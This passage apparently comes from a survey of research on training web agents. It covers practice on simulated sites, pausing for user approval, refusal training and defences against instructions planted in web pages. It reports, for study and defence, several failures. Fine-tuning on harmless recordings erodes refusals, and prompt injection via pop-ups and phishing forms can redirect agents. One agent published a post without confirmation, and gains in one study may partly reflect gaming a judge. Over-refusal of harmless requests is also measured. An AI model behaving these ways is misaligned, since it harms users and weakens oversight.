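Zhou and colleagues wanted agents that could find their own practice tasks, so they gave Claude 3 Sonnet the name of a well-known website and had it propose tasks that a person might do there. The agent attempts each task in at most ten steps, Claude judges the result, and training reinforces the successes. Because Claude is given only the website's name, some of its tasks are impossible, such as looking up film showtimes on OpenStreetMap. The agents are LLaVA-1.6 models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, and they choose numbered marks on a screenshot instead of writing coordinates.

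On the 13 WebVoyager sites where the agents had practised, success rose from 14.9% to 22.3% for the smaller model and from 22.2% to 33.0% for the larger one, a relative gain of about 50% for both. Both agents had first trained on demonstrations, so their scores before practice came from imitation alone. The researchers then wrote 500 tasks for 85 other sites.

In *OpAgent*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on live websites and tested it on 87 sites outside the training set. Their judge scores each attempt from 1 to 5 for completing the task, aiming actions correctly and being efficient. Useless steps, such as clicking an empty spot and leaving the screen unchanged, also incur a small penalty. *WebGym* tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on sites that its training tasks did not cover.

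| Agent | State before practice | Test sites | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 7B | fine-tuned on demonstrations | 85 | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 34B | fine-tuned on demonstrations | 85 | 16.1% | 21.4% |
| *WebGym*, 8B | general model | sites outside training | 26.2% | 42.9% |
| Guo and colleagues, 72B | general model | 87 | 2.01 out of 5 | 3.56 out of 5 |

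All four agents improved. The 7-billion-parameter agent of Zhou and colleagues gained 7.2 points on new sites and 7.4 on the practice sites, so it probably learned mostly skills that carry over to other sites, rather than the layouts of the 13 practice sites. The 34-billion-parameter agent gained 5.3 points on new sites and 10.8 on the practice sites, so some of what it learned was specific to those sites.

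The test has two weaknesses. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote both the practice tasks and the test tasks, so the style of request was familiar even though the sites were new. The demonstrations came from 85 websites outside WebVoyager, and if these overlap with the 85 test sites, the agents had already been trained on some of them before practising.

The smaller and larger agents improved in different ways. The smaller agent often made up answers, and the share of its attempts that failed this way fell from 37% to 23%. The larger agent mostly failed at carrying out actions, and the share of its attempts that failed this way fell from 45% to 21%. Writing a thought before each action also helped with generalisation, since a version without thoughts improved on its practice tasks but did much worse on the test tasks.

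The result from Guo and colleagues is harder to interpret. Their training reward came largely from the same kind of judge that scored the test, so part of the rise from 2.01 to 3.56 could reflect learning to score well with that judge. The final agent was also fine-tuned on its own best attempts between rounds of practice, while a version that only practised reached 3.09. In a separate experiment, they raised Qwen3-VL-32B's best-of-five score on WebArena from 27.4% to 38.1%, but the model had practised on the test's own tasks, without the answers, so the gain doesn't measure how well it would do on new sites.

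*WebGym* has the largest gain in success rate on new sites. Its agent scored well above GPT-5, which reached 29.8% on the same test with numbered marks on its screenshots. The paper's ablations also test whether a wider range of websites helps, a question BrowserForge left open.

| Change in training | Best score on new sites |
|---|---|
| half of the subdomains, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0% |
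| all subdomains, mostly medium and hard tasks | 34.5% |
| all subdomains, only easy tasks | 36.9% |
| all subdomains, tasks drawn evenly from the pool | 38.2% |
| the same, with a third fewer steps allowed | 42.9% |

Wider coverage added 3.5 points, about four times the difference between two repeated runs. The effect is real but modest compared with the total gain from practice. Practising on many easy tasks and ending failing attempts sooner together added more than twice as much. Sampling evenly from the pool gives about 25 easy tasks for every 5 medium and 1 hard, so the agent succeeds more often and has more to learn from. All of these scores are each run's best on the test set at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

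### Simulated sites and exact checks

Live websites limit what an agent can practise, because developers have to keep it from taking binding actions and some sites block it. In *WebGym*, the share of blocked attempts rose as training went on. A simulated site removes these limits because it runs on the developer's own computers and a program can restore it to its starting state after every attempt.

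For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues built six simulated websites, which cover email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling. For each site, people first recorded themselves using a similar service. A coding agent turned the recordings into a specification and wrote the site, with a working database behind it. Reviewers reported buttons that didn't work and inconsistent behaviour, and the agent fixed them, usually over three to five rounds. The database holds fictional data that is consistent across records. The email site, for instance, contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with project threads and matching calendar invitations.

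Because developers control a simulated site's database, they can check what the agent did. Suppose the task is to cancel Thursday's project meeting. A program compares the database before and after the attempt and lists every row that changed. A language model then judges whether those changes match the task. An agent that also deleted Friday's meeting would fail, even if its last screenshot looked right. For tasks that only require answering a question, the program has the correct answer in advance. Awadallah and colleagues report that these checks make fewer errors than the judge they use for live sites, and they prefer a simulated version of a task whenever one is possible.

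Three agents were tested on new tasks from the six sites. Fara-7B had trained only on the open web, while Fara-1.5 had trained on recordings of its teacher, GPT-5.4, working on these same sites.

| Site | Fara-7B | Fara-1.5, 9 billion | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 16.4% | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| Calendar | 11.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Streaming | 21.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Machine learning | 11.5% | 77.0% | 86.0% |
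| Stay | 18.0% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
| Scheduling | 34.3% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Average | 18.8% | 71.8% | 79.4% |

The 53-point gap between the two Fara models overstates the value of simulated sites. Fara-1.5 also had a better starting model and better recordings, and Fara-7B could not complete some of the tasks because it was trained to stop before binding steps. The gap was also measured only on familiar sites, since the training and test tasks come from the same six. Still, the result shows that a small model can learn tasks that are unsafe to practice on the open web and score within eight points of its teacher.

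Fara-1.5 learned by imitating recordings of a teacher using the simulated sites. It did not practise on them itself, although the same resets and checks would suit reinforcement learning.

### From a copy to the original

A simulated site is useful for the open web only if what an agent learns there carries over to live sites. Awadallah and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B on copies of four WebVoyager sites. Its success rate on the live originals was ten points higher than that of a version trained on less data, all from other sites. The table gives the result for each site.

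| Live site | Without the copies | With the copies | Full Fara-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

The copies helped on all four sites, even though the originals had different layouts, advertisements and slower pages.

An agent that trains on a copy of GitHub has already learned its layout, so testing it on the live GitHub measures whether the copy is faithful enough to stand in for the original. This is useful to a company that wants an agent for its own booking system, because it can train the agent on a copy without risk to real customers. Finding out whether the same training helps on a site that nobody has copied requires a test on other sites. The full Fara-1.5 did better on all four original sites than the model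 trained with the targeted copies, so a large and varied training set helped at least as much as training on copies of those sites.

### Building sites in large numbers

A person can't build thousands of practice sites by hand, so several projects have given most of the work to coding agents. People remain closely involved in *WebHarbor*, whose 57 contributors spent about five months building its 153 copies of real websites. They start from a list of tasks, and the coding agents build only the pages, data and functions that those tasks need, plus enough similar items to prevent shortcuts. In a pilot of 26 sites, 13 had faulty images or layouts and 14 had broken or shallow functions, and the coding agents often missed these faults. People now review each site two or three times, for one to two hours each time.

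Of the 3,518 tasks, 1,117 require logging in and 1,253 make lasting changes, such as booking something or saving an item. Live benchmarks leave out many tasks like these.

*WebHarbor* used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter agent on 2,288 tasks from 123 of the copies. The test has 306 tasks, an average of two per site, so only about 60 come from the 30 copies that were new to the agent. Practice raised the test score by 0.9 points, or three tasks, under exact checking, and by more when a language model judged. *WebHarbor* describes the agent as competitive with leading open agents on live benchmarks, which suggests that it works well outside the copies. But because the gain under exact checking was so small, it is unclear how much of that ability came from the practice.

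In *AutoWebWorld*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed people and judges from the process almost entirely. They first describe a site as a finite state machine, which lists every state the site can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another. A state consists of a page and its settings, such as a product page with the colour set to blue and no size chosen. Each action has a condition, so "add to cart" works only once the user has chosen a colour and a size. A coding agent then writes a site that follows these rules.

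Because the program has the whole map, it can find a path without an agent. It starts from the first page and tries every permitted action, then every permitted action from each resulting state, until it reaches a goal. The first path it finds is the shortest. For the product above, the path is to choose a size and then add the item to the cart. The program replays each path on the generated site and discards any that fail. Language models write the instruction and the thoughts that go with each path.

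This produced 11,663 recordings on 29 sites, averaging 21.9 steps each, for about $447. Each recording cost $0.04, compared with $1 for a verified Fara-7B recording, and writing the thoughts accounted for most of the cost. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on 16,000 of the steps completed 27.4% of WebVoyager tasks within 15 steps, more than the other agents in the comparison, and its score rose as the researchers added data. One of the generated sites imitates GitHub, which is also in WebVoyager, so the test does not consist entirely of unfamiliar sites. The recordings follow shortest paths, which contain no mistakes, so an agent can't learn from them how to recover from one.

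In *INFINITEWEB*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to generate varied websites with rewards that suit reinforcement learning. Each site starts from a short description and an image of a real web page, which keeps the sites from all looking alike. The coding agents write tests for the functions that the tasks need and repair the code until the tests pass. The site also records progress, such as whether the user has searched, opened a product, put it in the cart and paid. This allows partial credit, so a model can learn from a hard task even if no attempt completes it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score on OSWorld rose with each 200 training tasks added, from 24.5% before training to 31.4% after 600 tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, training on the generated sites added 5.7 points.

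The gain on OSWorld is notable because OSWorld tests desktop programs, which look little like the generated web pages. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoftwareGym*, found a larger effect by generating desktop software. Their 182 programs span twelve categories, and the pipeline makes versions of the same kind of program differ in layout. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B only on recordings from these programs and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks, with no OSWorld program or task in the training data. The share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 41.4% to 57.0%. This is a cleaner test of unfamiliar software than any of the replica experiments, although generated programs such as an image editor still have functions similar to those of the real ones in OSWorld. Web agents would need a separate test.

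## Teaching the agent to stop, ask and refuse

Most recordings end with a finished task, so an agent that imitates them learns to keep going. But some steps need the user's approval first, and an agent shouldn't carry out some requests at all. Developers therefore also train the agent on recordings in which it pauses, asks a question or declines.

### When to consult the user

A critical point is a step at which the agent should consult the user before acting. Awadallah and colleagues counted three kinds of step as critical points for Fara-7B: using personal details to complete a transaction, communicating on the user's behalf, and doing something hard to reverse.

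Fara-7B's training recordings stop at these critical points. After every action, the supervising agent checked whether the browsing agent had reached one, and this check overruled all its other judgements. If it had, the program disabled every action except stopping, so the browsing agent wrote out why it couldn't continue. Fara-7B trained on these explanations, which Awadallah and colleagues believe help it recognise new kinds of critical point.

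Fara-7B stopped in time on 19 of 23 tasks on copies of popular sites. In two of the other four, it only marked an email as read, and in a third it liked a post, as the user had requested. The only serious mistake was in the fourth, where it published a post without confirmation.

A user can approve the step and let the agent continue. In a demonstration by Awadallah and colleagues, Fara-7B buys a game controller, pausing for approval at each critical point. But its training data had no examples of what to do after approval. Fara-1.5 learns to ask and then to complete the step if the user agrees. The simulated sites make it possible to record examples of this.

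How much the agent has to ask depends on the request. In the Fara-1.5 pipeline, a language model answers three questions about each task, using the instruction and the screenshots:

1. If the task requires an irreversible action, did the user explicitly authorise it?
2. Did the user give all the details of the task, such as travel dates?
3. Did the user give the personal details that the site requires, such as an email address?

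Three yes-or-no answers give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. The examples are shortened versions of those that Awadallah and colleagues give.

| Permission | Task details | Personal details | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | book a flight |
| no | yes | no | book the standard room for December 20 to 25 |
| no | no | yes | sign me up, with name, email and phone number |
| no | yes | yes | register me for the March 15 workshop, with name, email and phone number |
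| yes | no | no | book a flight, with permission to submit the purchase |
| yes | yes | no | register me for the March 15 workshop and submit |
| yes | no | yes | sign me up, with name and email, and submit |
| yes | yes | yes | fill in a contact form with the details and topic given, and submit |

When the user asks to book a flight without giving details, the agent should work out which fields the page requires, ask the user for that information and fill it in. It repeats this on every page, then asks for permission to submit and does so only if the user agrees. For the contact form, it should fill in everything and submit without pausing.

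A request to book something doesn't count as permission to complete the booking. The agent will therefore sometimes ask a question the user thinks they have already answered, but an unnecessary question does much less harm than an unwanted purchase.

A judge then checks whether the solver behaved as the case requires. If the solver crossed a critical point without approval, the pipeline discards the whole trajectory, even if the solver otherwise did the task correctly. The judge also checks whether the solver invented personal details instead of asking for them.

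Awadallah and colleagues repeated the critical-point test on Fara-1.5 and report that all three model sizes stop about as often as Fara-7B did. The main web benchmarks barely measure how well the agent asks questions, because no user is there to answer. Whenever Fara-1.5 asks one, the test software sends a fixed reply telling it to continue without making up information or crossing a critical point.

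### Refusing harmful requests

WebTailBench-Refusals has 111 harmful requests in seven categories, including illegal activities, deception and harassment. The MolmoWeb 2 result comes from Ai2 and the others from Awadallah and colleagues.

| Agent | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Fara-1.5, all three sizes | 100% |
| MolmoWeb 2 27B | 95.5% |
| Fara-7B | 81.9% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 69.3% |
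| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.4% |

Fara-1.5's perfect score is weak evidence that it would refuse unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, because it trained on tasks closely related to the test tasks. Awadallah and colleagues made its refusal examples by having a language model write variants of harmful tasks from this same benchmark, with new wording and context.

Fara-7B's results are more informative, and suggest that training on refusals carries over to requests from other sources. Fara-7B also trained on requests similar to those in WebTailBench-Refusals, but it refused 94.2% of the requests in AgentHarm-Chat, a separate benchmark on which Awadallah and colleagues think it has no such advantage. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which started from the same base model, refused 3.8%.

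None of these scores measures how often an agent refuses harmless requests that only sound dangerous, so an agent that refused everything would also score 100%.

### Harmless recordings and harmful requests

Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can make a model more likely to carry out harmful ones. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three text models on web-navigation recordings that contained no harmful tasks. They tested the models on the ordinary tasks of WebArena-Lite and on 63 harmful web tasks from their own benchmark, WebDojo. Each cell gives the figures before and after fine-tuning.

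| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed many more harmful tasks after training. Hahm and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of refusals, but on the web tasks only Llama refused less often. The other two had hardly refused anything before training, and they completed more harmful tasks because they had become more skilled. Qwen2.5-7B neither refused nor completed 52 of the 63 harmful tasks before training, and 19 afterwards.

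*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar effect without fine-tuning. The study gave agents written instructions and refined those instructions using feedback from harmless tasks only. The agents then committed more safety violations when given harmful requests, probably because better instructions make any workflow easier to complete.

The code-writing experiments by Hahm and colleagues are better evidence that fine-tuning also makes models more willing to carry out harmful tasks. After fine-tuning on harmless code tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's success on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.8%, but it carried out 66.1% of harmful tasks, up from 43.4%, and its refusals fell from 15.2% to 2.6%. The other two open models also refused less, and refusals by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from about 20% to 3%.

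Fine-tuning probably reduces refusals in part by changing the first few words of the response. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Agent recordings almost always begin with a step towards the goal, so training on them makes those openings more likely. The model's internal activations may still differ between harmful and harmless requests. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these activations, and it still identified harmful requests in agents that no longer refused them.

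*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a similar explanation for chat models, which can stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples. It argues that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism near the model's output that turns a harmful request into a refusal, which would also explain why refusals can be recovered.

### Restoring refusals

Hahm and colleagues propose a remedy called PING, which changes the opening words of the agent's responses. Adding "I can't" to the start of every response made the fine-tuned Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but also cut its success on ordinary tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. To find a better opening, PING has a language model propose five candidates in each of 20 rounds, building on the best ones so far. It scores each candidate by adding the share of harmful tasks refused to the share of ordinary tasks completed,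 and keeps the one with the highest total. On the web tasks, this raised the refusal rate by an average of 68.3 points and lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by 1.8 points. The method needs no further training, but the developer has to control how each response begins.

A developer can also put refusals into the training data. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did this with a Qwen3.5-9B agent that works from screenshots. They measured its safety on OS-BLIND, a benchmark whose instructions sound harmless. According to *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a user might only want to save a document or install a program, but the files or pages involved contain a danger such as a phishing form or harmful code.

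Their training set has 2,199 recordings of ordinary tasks, 460 in which the agent avoids a hazard and still finishes, and 81 refusals.

| Recordings used for fine-tuning | OSWorld tasks completed | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
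| all three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| all three kinds, then practice | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Training on ordinary tasks did not make the model less safe here, but the model had avoided harm on only 5.0% of tasks beforehand, so its safety could not fall much further. Most of the improvement in safety came from the 81 refusals, which make up about 3% of the recordings. When they were left out of the training mixture, the model avoided harm on only 13.0% of tasks. Replacing the hazard recordings with extra refusals lowered the OSWorld score by 6.5 points and did not clearly improve safety. Later reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks reduced the safety gain by only two points.

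The OS-BLIND figure counts every attempt that doesn't end in harm, so an agent that gets stuck scores the same as one that recognises the danger.

Removing harmful actions from recordings may not make them safe to train on. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that a student trained on tool-use recordings from a model prompted to behave badly became misaligned even after the researchers filtered out the harmful actions. Without such prompts, the result depended on which model produced the recordings. A developer therefore has reason to check a teacher's safety as well as its success rate. Qwen3.7-Plus, the teacher Kang and colleagues used for ordinary tasks, avoided harm on only 5% of OS-BLIND.

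### Refusing in words and refusing to point

A model that refuses in conversation may still give the coordinates for a harmful action. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) asked five models the same harmful questions about images, once for a written answer and once for a point or box. When the requests involved direct harm, the models refused an average of 62.9% of those asking for a written answer but only 19.4% of those asking for a point or box. Telling the models to refuse dangerous requests narrowed this gap for some models but did not close it for any.

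They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different kinds of safety examples. The last column gives refusals of harmless requests on MOSSBench, which tests for excessive caution.

| Safety examples used | Harmful, written answer refused | Harmful, box refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| written answers only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 27.3% |
| boxes only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 55.0% |
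| both | 92.9% | 96.5% | 24.7% |

Safety examples with written answers made the model worse at refusing to point. Examples in the pointing form improved both kinds of refusal, but on their own they made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests. With a mix of both forms, the model refused 24.7% of harmless requests, and its accuracy on ordinary pointing tasks hardly changed (65.5% before and 65.4% after).

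These were single requests about images, mostly not screenshots, so the size of the gap may differ for web agents. But a web agent also acts by giving coordinates, and the result suggests that its refusal examples should have the same form as its recorded steps.

### Instructions planted in web pages

A harmless request can also go wrong if the page contains a prompt injection, which is text that someone places where an agent will read it, to make the agent do something the user didn't request. A screenshot agent receives the user's words and the page's words in the same input, so it has to learn which to follow.

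Few measurements test this ability separately. Fara-7B avoided harmful behaviour in 9 of 13 adversarial tasks, which included phishing attempts and malicious pop-ups. In the other four, it opened links to local or cached files, which the browser's protections then blocked. Awadallah and colleagues describe Fara-1.5 as robust to planted instructions in an internal test but give no figures.

Kang and colleagues' hazard recordings cover planted text and notes, deceptive pop-ups, imitation websites and stray login details. A program checks for the hazard after every step, so it rejects any attempt in which the agent falls for the trap, even if the agent later undoes the damage. Adding these recordings to the ordinary ones raised harm avoidance on OS-BLIND by 6.3 points, but that benchmark mixes planted instructions with other dangers.

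*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) measured the effect of training separately, for text models that use software tools. Its method, MOSAIC, trains a model to plan, check whether the next step is safe, and then act or refuse. A judge compares pairs of attempts, and reinforcement learning favours the better one. Across four open models, MOSAIC raised refusals of planted instructions by up to 25 points, though the benefits varied by model.

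Awadallah and colleagues still warn that planted instructions may succeed against Fara-7B. They recommend limiting which sites the agent can visit, keeping passwords from it, and having a person watch it, able to stop it at any time.
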